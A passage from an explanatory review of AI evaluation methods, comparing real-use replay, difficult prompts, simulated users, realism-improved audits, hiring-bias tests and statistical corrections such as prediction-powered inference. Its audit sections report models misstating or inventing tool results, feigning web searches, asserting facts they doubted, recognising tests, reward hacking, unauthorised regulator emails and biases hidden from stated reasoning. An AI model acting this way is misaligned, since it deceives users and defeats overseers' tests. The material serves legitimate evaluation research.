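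Across three releases, the real rate of a behaviour covered by the difficult prompts rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts in seven (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts had drawn no such content from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

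Difficult prompts can give a misleading picture of behaviour in use, as the results for non-violent crime show. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7 percent of the prompts on this subject, and its successor, GPT-5.4, gave none. But among real users, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from older models were evidently a poor sample of those that would draw them from GPT-5.4.

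### How close the forecasts came

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
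| Presenting information as true despite doubting it in its reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were much better than assuming no change, and the last three were worse. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better because of its two worst misses, on doubtful facts and on the browser. It did better across the other 18 behaviours, but nobody could have known in advance which two to leave out.

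The simulation was most useful for behaviours whose rates changed. It beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only three of the nine more stable ones. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

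The browser forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations, so that both the model and the prompts matched real use. The rate was still far off, so the main problem was a difference between the test system and the live one. They suspect the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed. Without such differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. An auditor who invents the prompts usually has to invent the surrounding system too, so good prompts alone won't make the predicted rates accurate.

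There is modest evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the difficult prompts do. Its estimates were closer on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues had registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but after the release they replaced them with forecasts from an improved system, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. With the original forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

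Both sets of prompts came from real users, so this comparison shows that representative prompts forecast misbehaviour better than prompts chosen for their difficulty. It is weaker evidence about generated prompts, because Williams and colleagues didn't use any to forecast rates. Tools such as Petri and Bloom, in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke another, also concentrate on difficult situations. The rates of misbehaviour they find are probably distorted in the same way, but this experiment didn't measure that.

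Even representative prompts go out of date. The rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models would show more of a behaviour 64 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Old conversations with other models are therefore somewhat useful, including to outside auditors, who can't see the recent ones.

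### Customers written by a language model

The most direct comparison of generated prompts with real use is *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brazilian bank Nubank. It tested four versions of a chatbot that helps customers with card deliveries. A simulator called Snowglobe invented customers, each with a goal and a way of speaking, and had them talk to the chatbot. When the chatbot looked something up, Snowglobe also invented the results. An automated judge scored 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version on five kinds of failure.

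The simulation identified the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, and Kendall's tau was 0.67. With only four versions, a random order would match the real ranking at least this well one time in six. For the worst version, the simulated failure score differed from the real one by 12 percentage points.

The simulated customers wrote far too much. Customers wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89 percent of real conversations, but in only 22 percent of simulated ones. Seven of the bank's experts were shown 100 conversations with one version and correctly identified 77 of them as real or simulated.

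Alcobaça and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol play the customers using the same background material but without Snowglobe's planning. In this test, the version that was best in real use came last. By a standard measure of text similarity, neither kind of simulated conversation was consistently closer to the real ones. So, as with the generated faces, an auditor couldn't have picked the better test by its resemblance to real data.

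Nubank used the simulator to choose what to try on customers. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of a later chatbot, it picked one based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5 and adjusted its instructions further. In a live comparison, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This shows that the simulator can lead to a good choice, but not that the rejected configurations were worse, because customers never used them. The team set up the simulator using 4,000 real conversations, so the bank could not have run this test without its own records. Some of the team work for the company that makes Snowglobe.

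### Search queries that favour their author's relatives

A generated test can also favour some systems over others. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a test collection for search engines with 51 real queries, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older language model. Both people and GPT-4 had judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. Most search systems scored higher on the generated queries than on the real ones, which were shorter and more often began with "what". An auditor using the generated queries would have overestimated how good most of the systems were.

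Systems built on GPT models gained the most from GPT-4's queries and judgments. A statistical model that allowed for query length and difficulty partly confirmed this. GPT-4 scored every type of system higher than people did, and it gave GPT-based systems a small extra advantage on one of two measures. On the other, the extra advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The statistical model estimated only GPT-4's favouritism as a judge, so the evidence that its queries also favour GPT-based systems is a pattern in the scores, not a separate estimate.

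The generated tests reproduced the order of the systems better than their scores, with moderate to high rank agreement with the real tests. But a buyer comparing a GPT-based search engine with a close rival could still choose wrongly, and 18 queries are too few to estimate how often. Using several unrelated models to write the test would at least make it less likely to favour one competitor.

### Recognising the test

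Williams and colleagues measured test recognition by showing transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In some of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

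Nobody in ordinary use asks the model whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for signs that it thought it was. Such signs appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of transcripts from tests for scheming and cheating, but in only 0.018 percent of real conversations. Replayed conversations were much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on every measure. Starting with a real conversation therefore removes most of the clues that it is a test, even though a different system writes the next reply.

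How often models appear to recognise a disguised test depends on how the question is worded. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models about the purpose of requests to rank job, loan and hospital cases. When the models were given a list of possible answers, they labelled 70 percent of disguised racial bias tests as fairness tests, but also 74 percent of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. When they answered in their own words, they identified a disguised test in only 2 percent of answers. An auditor who used only the list would have concluded that the disguise had failed.

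#### Making generated audits more realistic

Models recognise fully generated audits more easily than replayed conversations. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, gave models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If a model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

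They then tried to improve the audits by having the auditing model draft four possible messages for each turn. A copy of the target model criticised each draft and the auditing model revised it, a process they repeated once. The copy then picked the draft that looked most like real use. The table shows how often the audits won.

| Target model | Ordinary Petri audit | After revision |
|---|---|---|
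| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These gains may be overstated, because copies of the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the final transcripts. CLIP had a similar set of three roles in ZOOM. After the revisions, the models also made fewer remarks about being tested. This evidence is somewhat more independent, because two other models scored those remarks.

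For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target model inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, so that it had real instructions and tools. This raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for GPT-5.5. Adding a version of the revision method raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9 percent.

The subject matter could explain part of the remaining gap, since few programmers ask a model to sabotage a competitor. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore used Petri to recreate 50 real coding sessions from their first messages. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone reached a win rate of 20 percent. The models could still tell generated settings from real ones even when the task was ordinary.

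OpenAI came closer by giving its simulator far more real material. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions of the company's own employees, using a language model to make up the results of the target model's actions. Without the extra material, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, records of similar actions and read-only network services. They had tuned the simulator against this judge, so another judge might be better at telling the two apart. The result still suggests that a language model can simulate an environment convincingly when it has detailed records, which outside auditors normally lack.

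#### Realism changes what the audit finds

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiment, the judges rated the Claude and Gemini models' behaviour as more concerning on average in the more realistic audits, but GPT-5.5's as less concerning. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to ignore it and could reach no person for advice. The realistic versions rarely combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, often refused openly harmful requests but went along with similar ones when they came up gradually in routine work.

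The revised audits also drifted from their instructions. GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, for keeping to the assigned subject, mainly because its criticism of the drafts rarely mentioned that subject. Concerning behaviour still fell in the audits that stayed on the subject, so drift doesn't explain the whole fall. But an auditor who compares scores before and after such revisions is partly comparing different tests.

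The material given to the auditing model can have an even larger effect. When Slater and colleagues had Grok 4.5 audit another copy of itself, giving the auditing model real software code lowered the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3, while giving it transcripts from a related test raised the score to 9.1. The judges also rated the scenarios based on real code as more realistic. Models may cheat less in realistic settings, but the code may also have kept the auditing model from inventing situations that provoke cheating.

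The effect did not carry over reliably to other behaviours. With GPT-5.6 as the auditing model, the same code lowered DeepSeek's score for sycophancy from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from about 3.4 to 5.0. When Slater and colleagues switched to another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts made no clear difference, though a library of real code still lowered the scores in three of four combinations of models. They recommend trying several auditing models in a pilot. That would show how much the score varies, but we would need records of normal use to tell whether 1.3 or 9.1 is closer to it.

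### Realistic context in hiring audits

A few extra sentences in a prompt can change the result of a hiring audit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in names suggesting race or sex, along with an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less in how often they recommended an interview. When the prompt also included Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

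Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same company details. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black candidates and women, even after Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language from Meta's description. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the gaps.

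Test recognition is one possible reason for the difference, but the experiment didn't measure it. Another, simpler one is that a stricter hiring standard puts more candidates near the cutoff. If a model accepts nearly every candidate, few decisions are close enough for a name to change them.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) later found smaller gaps, even with real job postings. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured candidates with names common among white Americans by 2.1 points. Later models either showed no clear gap or favoured candidates with names common among Black Americans by up to 3.0 points. The prompts gave the employer, job title and location but didn't describe the company's culture. Most of the models also differed from those Karvonen and Marks tested, so the two studies don't show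 which details made the gaps larger.

Hiding the purpose of a test can also change its results. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models share out charitable aid, found larger differences between demographic groups when the prompts hid its purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for a similar effect in hiring, lending and hospital triage. The models always tied four applications that differed only in the name. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference.

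In the disguised version, the applications varied in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and every position in the list. The 36 planned comparisons covered rankings, ratings and yes/no decisions, and none showed a racial difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates as large as the largest one reported for charitable aid. Their data on lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

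Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was at least as large as any racial difference measured in the rankings. An audit that always listed one group's candidates first could therefore report a bias that came only from the order.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) shows that the choice of measure matters too. Across 18 models, the average gap between demographic groups was similar whether a model compared candidates directly or scored and shortlisted them. But scoring and shortlisting produced results further from the fair result expected for the task. None of these hiring studies compared its results with decisions the same models made for real employers, so they show that measured bias depends on the prompt, but not which prompt measures its size correctly.

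### Predicting a long test from a short one

Generated prompts can work well for a narrower purpose, such as finding which decisions are easy to sway. Language models often base decisions on documents picked by a search engine or recommendation system, and a one-sided selection can change the result even if none of the documents is false. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) tested whether a model's response to five documents predicts its response to 45 others.

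The documents were short posts about remote work, all written by a language model. In one version of the test, the posts favoured working in an office, and in the other they favoured working remotely, with arguments of matching strength and tone. The model then made six decisions about company policy, choosing an office-centred option (scored 0), a mixed one (1) or a remote-centred one (2). Usman measured the effect of the documents as

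Δ = average of (score after office posts − score after remote posts)

If a model chooses the mixed option after the office posts and the remote-centred option after the remote posts, Δ is 1 − 2 = −1. A Δ of zero means the selection made no difference on average. The unadjusted five-post value served as the forecast for the 45-post value.

Usman tried this on three model families not used to develop the method, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. Results from the short and long tests had a rank correlation of 0.855. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for a forecast that the documents would have no effect. For example, on Granite 4's choice of work-location policy, the short test gave −0.95 and the long test gave −1.00.

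When used as a warning system, the short test flagged any combination with an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction. It flagged nine of the 13 combinations that the long test showed to be susceptible, a sensitivity of 0.69, and raised no false alarms. But it predicted the wrong direction for one of those nine. Only five combinations were not susceptible, so these results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 45 percent.

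Passing the short test was much less informative than failing it. Nine combinations passed, but four of them turned out to be susceptible. Apertus's decision about how to organise teams moved by only 0.05 after five posts but by 0.35 after 45. Usman therefore recommends running the full test on some of the combinations that pass the short test, as well as on those that fail.

Both tests drew on the same collection of 100 generated posts, so the experiment shows that a small generated test can predict a larger one on the same subject. It doesn't show how the models would respond to real documents. Even a change of format weakened the prediction. When the models received the 45 posts together as retrieved documents instead of scrolling through them in a feed, the rank correlation across seven models was 0.63, which was not statistically significant.

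The short test also failed to predict the size of the effect in OpenAI's Codex agents, which Usman tested separately. It ranked their responses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.951, but the effects of the 45 posts were much smaller, and none was statistically significant after correction. On the question of how to judge employees' performance, one agent shifted by 0.70 after five posts and by 0.40 after 45.

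## Correcting generated results with a small real sample

An auditor whose generated test gives the wrong number can't fix it by generating more cases. Suppose a classifier is right on 86 percent of real photographs of snowy streets but on only 81 percent of generated ones, because the generator draws heavier snow. The five-point difference is the generator's bias. The typical error of the generated result combines this bias with chance:

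total error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/m)

where b is the bias, p is the classifier's accuracy on the generator's pictures, and m is the number of pictures. With 100 pictures, chance contributes 3.9 points and the total error is 6.4 points. With 10,000 pictures, chance contributes only 0.4 points, but the total error is still 5.0. With a million, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 80.9 to 81.1 percent, which looks very precise and excludes the right answer.

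A random sample of 48 labelled real photographs gives an unbiased estimate with a typical chance error of five points. A million generated pictures with a five-point bias are therefore about as accurate as those 48 photographs. If the bias were one point, they would be about as accurate as 1,200 real photographs. But the auditor needs real data to find out how large the bias is.

### Automatic labels and generated inputs

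"Synthetic data" can mean two things in this work. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) use the term for labels that a model assigns to real inputs. In most of the tests described so far, a generator made the inputs as well. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) calls such samples "fully synthetic".

A small real sample is much better at correcting automatic labels than generated inputs. People and an automatic grader can judge the same real input, so the auditor can see exactly where the grader goes wrong. Generated pictures have no such overlap with the real sample. In the snow example, the auditor could estimate the bias as 81 − 86 = −5 points and subtract it from the generated result:

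81% − (81% − 86%) = 86%

But 86 percent is just the accuracy on the real sample, because the contribution of the generated pictures has cancelled out. To learn anything more from them, the auditor has to assume something about the bias, for example that it is the same for another classifier.

| | Automatic labels on real inputs | Wholly generated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Many real inputs, some of which people have labelled | A generator, and real data to train or check it |
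| Main assumption | The labelled inputs are a random sample of the population | The generated cases are like the real ones in mix and difficulty |
| Guarantee | With enough labels, a 95 percent interval contains the true value about 95 percent of the time | None, unless the assumption holds |
| Effect of a poor model | Less precision | A wrong estimate |

### Prediction-powered inference

The standard method for correcting automatic labels is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the labels. In the form that *PERRY* (2025) gives, applied here to accuracy, the estimate is

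(1/N) Σ g(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over N unlabelled real inputs, and g is 1 if the grader marks the target model's answer right and 0 if wrong. The second sum runs over n real inputs that people have also judged, and y is their verdict. The first term makes the estimate precise, and the second removes the grader's bias.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot answers customers correctly. An automatic grader marks 88 percent of the answers right on 10,000 real questions. On another 200 questions, which the auditor has drawn at random and people have also judged, the grader marks 87 percent right and the people 81 percent. They disagree on 20 answers. The grader is too generous on 16 of them and too harsh on four, so on balance it is too generous by 12 in 200, or six points. The corrected estimate is 88 − 6 = 82 percent, with a standard error of

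√((0.10 − 0.06²)/200 + 0.88 × 0.12/10,000) = 2.2 percentage points

where 0.10 is the share of answers on which they disagree. The 200 human labels alone would give 81 percent, with a standard error of 2.8 points. To get down to 2.2 points without the grader, people would have to label about 312 answers.

Grading more answers would hardly help. Even with a million, the standard error would still round to 2.2 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

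A poor grader can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If the grader had been too generous on 26 answers and too harsh on 14, the estimate would still be 82 percent, but its standard error would be 3.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the grader's verdicts in both terms by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the poor grader, λ is about 0.3 and the standard error falls to 2.7 points. For the original grader, λ is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 81.7 percent and a standard error of 2.1 points.

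Boyeau and colleagues tested both versions on data with known answers. For five ImageNet classifiers, they used each classifier's confidence in its own top answer in place of a separate grader. The method made the human labels as useful as a set about 50 percent larger. For models that predict the effects of protein mutations, the tuned version achieved a similar gain, but the untuned version did worse than the labels alone. For chatbots, the labels were people's choices between two answers, and GPT-4o mini was the grader. The gain there was 20 to 25 percent, so 200 human labels with the method were as useful as 240 to 250 without it.

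The guarantee depends on how the auditor picks the inputs for people to label. In one experiment, Boyeau and colleagues used a labelled sample that favoured images a classifier associated with one class. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 90 percent of the time did so 50 percent of the time with 50 labels and 16 percent with 500, because the extra labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value. When they gave less weight to the kinds of images that the sample contained too often, the intervals contained the true accuracy between 91 and 94 percent of the time. An auditor who labels only the conversations that led to complaints would have the same problem.

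### Estimating accuracy in small groups

Sometimes an auditor has so few real cases from a group that chance is the main source of error in the accuracy estimate. In a random test set of 2,100 people, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about 21 members. If a model is right on 80 percent of the group, the standard error of an estimate from 21 cases is nearly nine percentage points. An estimate from generated cases could be more accurate even with a bias of four points.

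van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, built a method for this, 3S Testing, which works on tables of records. They train a generator on the real test set, have it produce many records from the small group, and run the target model on them. The generator supplies the correct answers too. No new information enters the process, but the generator can learn from all 2,100 records how age, education and income go together, then apply those patterns to the group of 21.

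Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets, measuring its errors against a much larger real test set. For groups defined by two features, such as race and sex, its estimates were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the smaller real test set. This comparison is hard to interpret because most of the 20.3-point error must have a cause other than chance. They excluded groups with fewer than 100 records, and in groups of at least that size, chance should produce an average error of no more than about four points in accuracy.

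Their results for five racial groups in US census data are more useful. In this experiment, they trained the generator on the target model's training data, which was larger than the test set. The table gives the median error across seven target models, in percentage points.

| Group's share of the data | Real test records, roughly | Error of 3S | Error of the real records | 3S closer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
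| 86% | 1,800 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 2 of 7 models |
| 9% | 190 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2 of 7 |
| 3% | 60 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7 of 7 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 6 of 7 |
| 1% | 20 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5 of 7 |

The real records were usually better for the two largest groups, and 3S was usually better for the three smallest. Here the advantage switched somewhere between 60 and 190 real records, but that point will differ with the dataset and the generator.

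The generator's bias can also be large in a group of moderate size. In a separate comparison of generators, the best one had an error of 0.3 points for the largest group and 17.6 points for a group that made up 9 percent of the data. The larger error varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. An estimate from the group's roughly 190 real records would typically have been within three points of the truth.

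3S can estimate uncertainty by training five or ten generators from different random starting points and measuring how much their results vary. The resulting intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real data and contained the true value more often, but they don't account for errors that all the generators share. When a group had fewer than ten real records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data for such groups.

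#### What the generator must get right

3S relies on the generator to fill the gaps between the few real cases in a sparse region using patterns from the rest of the data. Suppose higher income usually means fewer missed loan payments, but not among seasonal workers, whose income arrives all at once. If the data include only 20 seasonal workers, the generator may apply the usual pattern to them. A credit model that has learned the same pattern will then do well on the generated records and badly on real seasonal workers. The method is therefore least reliable where the small group differs most from everyone else, and that difference is often why the auditor wanted to test the group.

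Van Breugel and colleagues choose the generator whose output is closest to real records they held back from training. This is a sensible check on the generator as a whole, but they hold back only a tenth of the data, which is about two records for a group of 21.

*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) shows why it is important to hold some real records back from the generator. It studies generated examples of a rare class, which developers add to training data. A common check is whether the nearest real record also belongs to the rare class, but the generator often used that record to make the example. Across four datasets, this check underestimated the share of invalid examples in 96 to 99 percent of the combinations of method and class imbalance. A check against withheld records was wrong by only four or five percentage points on average.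 "Invalid" here means only that the example lies where the common class is more likely. Real members of the rare class also fail this test where the two classes overlap, so a high share of invalid examples doesn't necessarily mean that the generator draws unrealistic cases.

An auditor who has plenty of unlabelled real records from people like those in the small group may not need to generate any. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to a single set of characteristics, such as those of a 70-year-old with a particular medical history, by concentrating on similar real cases. In its experiments, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

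#### Predicting a shift with 3S

Van Breugel and colleagues also used 3S to predict how models built on US prostate cancer records would perform on British patients. They took a few features, such as age, from the British data and had the generator fill in the rest of each record using patterns from the US data. The average error in predicted accuracy was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary US test set. The method requires the rest of a patient's record to depend on those features in the same way in both countries. When they used only one British feature, this condition did not hold and the estimates were worse.

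### A lower bound on the true error

In November 2025, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, published a mathematical bound that combines generated cases with a small labelled sample. Their method, OSYN, divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each centred on one real labelled case, and sorts the generated cases into these regions. With a chosen probability, the model's true error E satisfies

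E ≥ (√(E_G − ε − B + D) − √D)²

E_G is the model's error on the generated cases. ε measures how much the model's performance differs between generated and real cases in the same region. B accounts for random variation in the real sample and is smallest when many regions each hold a similar share of the generated cases. D accounts for random variation in the generated counts and shrinks towards zero as the number of generated cases grows.

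Suppose the error on generated cases is 20 percent, ε is four percentage points, and the auditor has generated enough cases to ignore D. With 500 real cases split equally among the regions, the allowance for the real sample, B, is 4.8 points if the auditor accepts a 10 percent chance that it is too small. The true error is then at least 11.2 percent. With only 50 real cases, B rises to 15.2 points and the lower bound falls to 0.8 percent, which is too low to be useful.

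The proof requires the real cases to be a random sample and the generated cases to fall into the regions as if the auditor had drawn them from the real population. Nobody knows the real proportions, so OSYN estimates them from the generator. It then makes the counts more equal, which keeps B small but may move them further from the real proportions.

The proof also shows that the generated cases contribute only an estimate of how common each kind of case is. It starts with the model's errors on the real cases, weighted by the share of generated cases in each region, and then replaces this weighted error with E_G − ε, which is never larger. The auditor would therefore get a bound at least as good from the real labels and the weights.

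Hoang Thanh and colleagues first tested OSYN on simulated data, where they could make the generator worse by known amounts. As the generator's distance from the real distribution increased, the gap between the bound and the true error grew from about 1.5 to 3.7 points (a correlation of 0.994).

They then used three real datasets on credit, bank marketing and income, with eight models each and 500 labelled cases. The bound was below the true error in all 24 tests, by 0.1 to 4.5 points. A lower limit from resampling the 500 cases was too high every time. But they had deliberately skewed the 500 cases so that 40 percent came from the rarer class, which makes up 12 percent of the bank data. Reweighting the labelled cases to the known class proportions would have been a fairer comparison. They had also trained the generator on the large real dataset they used to determine the true error, and an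 auditor wouldn't have that dataset.

A further test on the bank data used three generators trained on a small dataset instead. For a neural network with a true error of 10.5 percent, the raw generated estimates were 25 to 36 percentage points too high, while OSYN's bounds were less than two points below the true error. This is reassuring about OSYN, but it also suggests that its accuracy came mostly from the real labels.

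A lower bound can show that a model is worse than its developer claims. Showing that a model is good enough requires an upper bound, and Hoang Thanh and colleagues do not have one that an auditor can compute. They also have not tested OSYN on images or text, and several of its settings need to be chosen carefully.

### Choosing between models

A generated test can still pick the better of two models if its bias is the same for both. Shoshan and colleagues (2023) found that when labelled images are scarce, developers of image classifiers can choose between models using generated images instead of held-back real ones, which leaves more real images for training. Adjusting the error rates on generated images to match those on real images improved the choice considerably, so the generator's bias evidently mattered.

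The bias is especially likely to differ between models if one of them was trained on data from the generator that produced the test cases. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found that testing a model on data from the same generator as its training data overestimates its real performance, because both sets contain the generator's mistakes. Testing it on another generator's data reduced the overestimate.

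### How many real cases to label, and which

For an overall accuracy or failure rate, an auditor with real inputs can decide on the number of labels in four steps.

1. Fix the population and the margin of error before looking at any results. The auditor might want the chatbot's accuracy on last month's customer questions to within three points either way, with 95 percent confidence.
2. Draw about 200 inputs from that population at random. People label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
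3. Use these 200 to calculate how many labels the margin requires, with and without the grader.
4. Draw the remaining inputs at random, label them, and calculate the final estimate from all the labels together.

For a margin M, the number of labels needed without a grader is

n = p(1 − p) / (M/1.96)²

and with one it is

n = v / ((M/1.96)² − q(1 − q)/N)

where p is the accuracy according to people, q is the share of answers that the grader marks right, and v is the variance of the difference between their verdicts. In the chatbot example, v is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964.

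| Margin of error | Labels needed without the grader | Labels needed with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 237 | 151 |
| ±3 points | 657 | 431 |
| ±2 points | 1,479 | 1,031 |

The auditor can't be sure of these savings after labelling only the first 200 cases, because 20 disagreements in 200 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 7 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the auditor would need about 654 labels with the grader to reach a margin of error of three percentage points, almost as many as without it.

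An audit that reports on separate groups needs a sample from each one. Without a grader, a margin of five points for each of five groups takes about 237 labels per group, or 1,185 in total, even if one group is only 1 percent of the population. Finding 237 members of that group by random sampling would mean drawing about 23,700 inputs, so the auditor should sort the inputs by group before choosing which to label.

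When only the overall figure matters, the auditor can use fewer labels by concentrating them on groups where the grader is unreliable. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between human and grader verdicts. Suppose the grader is wrong on 5 percent of ordinary questions and 40 percent of legal ones, with errors equally common in both directions. If legal questions make up a tenth of the total, they should get about 24 percent of the labels.

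Generated tests can also help the auditor decide which real cases to label. If a search with generated questions suggests that the chatbot does badly on cancelled bank cards, the auditor can take half the labels from real questions on that subject, even if it accounts for only 5 percent of the total. Suppose people find that the chatbot is right on 60 percent of those questions and 85 percent of the others. The auditor must then weight the two results by their real shares:

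0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 85% = 83.75%

The unweighted average of the labelled sample would be 72.5 percent.

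## Who can audit without a curated set, and what they still need

A company that runs a chatbot can draw 200 customer questions at random and pay people to label the answers, but a journalist investigating the same chatbot doesn't have access to those questions. Generated cases seem most useful to people in the journalist's position. Luo and colleagues presented ZOOM, their method for finding classifier weaknesses, as an effort to "democratize" model diagnosis and lower its cost.

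Some features of ZOOM support the claim. Its code is public, and once it is installed, a user can switch to a new classifier or attribute without retraining the system. Trying another attribute only takes typing a phrase, and the exact wording isn't critical. For the perceived-age classifier, Luo and colleagues got similar results whether the prompt described a picture or a portrait of a person with the attribute.

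The ZOOM researchers didn't test whether people without machine learning training can use the method to run an audit. The 34 participants in their user study, who all had at least an undergraduate education, only judged finished pictures. They didn't choose attributes, run the search or interpret its results. In a direct test, untrained people would audit a model with known flaws, some using the generator and others using whatever photographs they could find. Researchers would count how many of the reported failures also occurred on new real photographs. They should also count false alarms, because a newcomer might reasonably mistake the highest bar in any ZOOM histogram for a finding.

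ZOOM leaves the choice of what to test to the user, and people affected by a model may be better at making that choice than its developers. For example, if a face recognition gate rejects someone every time they change their hairstyle, they already have a precise hypothesis that hairstyle affects the model's decision. With a generator, they could test it without first collecting hundreds of photographs.

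### What each auditor gains

The table describes typical situations. A large hospital may have better data and more specialists than a small developer.

| Auditor | Usually lacks | What generation supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | Labelled data, money, technical staff, access beyond the public product | Matched cases that test a suspicion from members' own experience | Somebody to run and check the test, and records showing how often the problem occurs |
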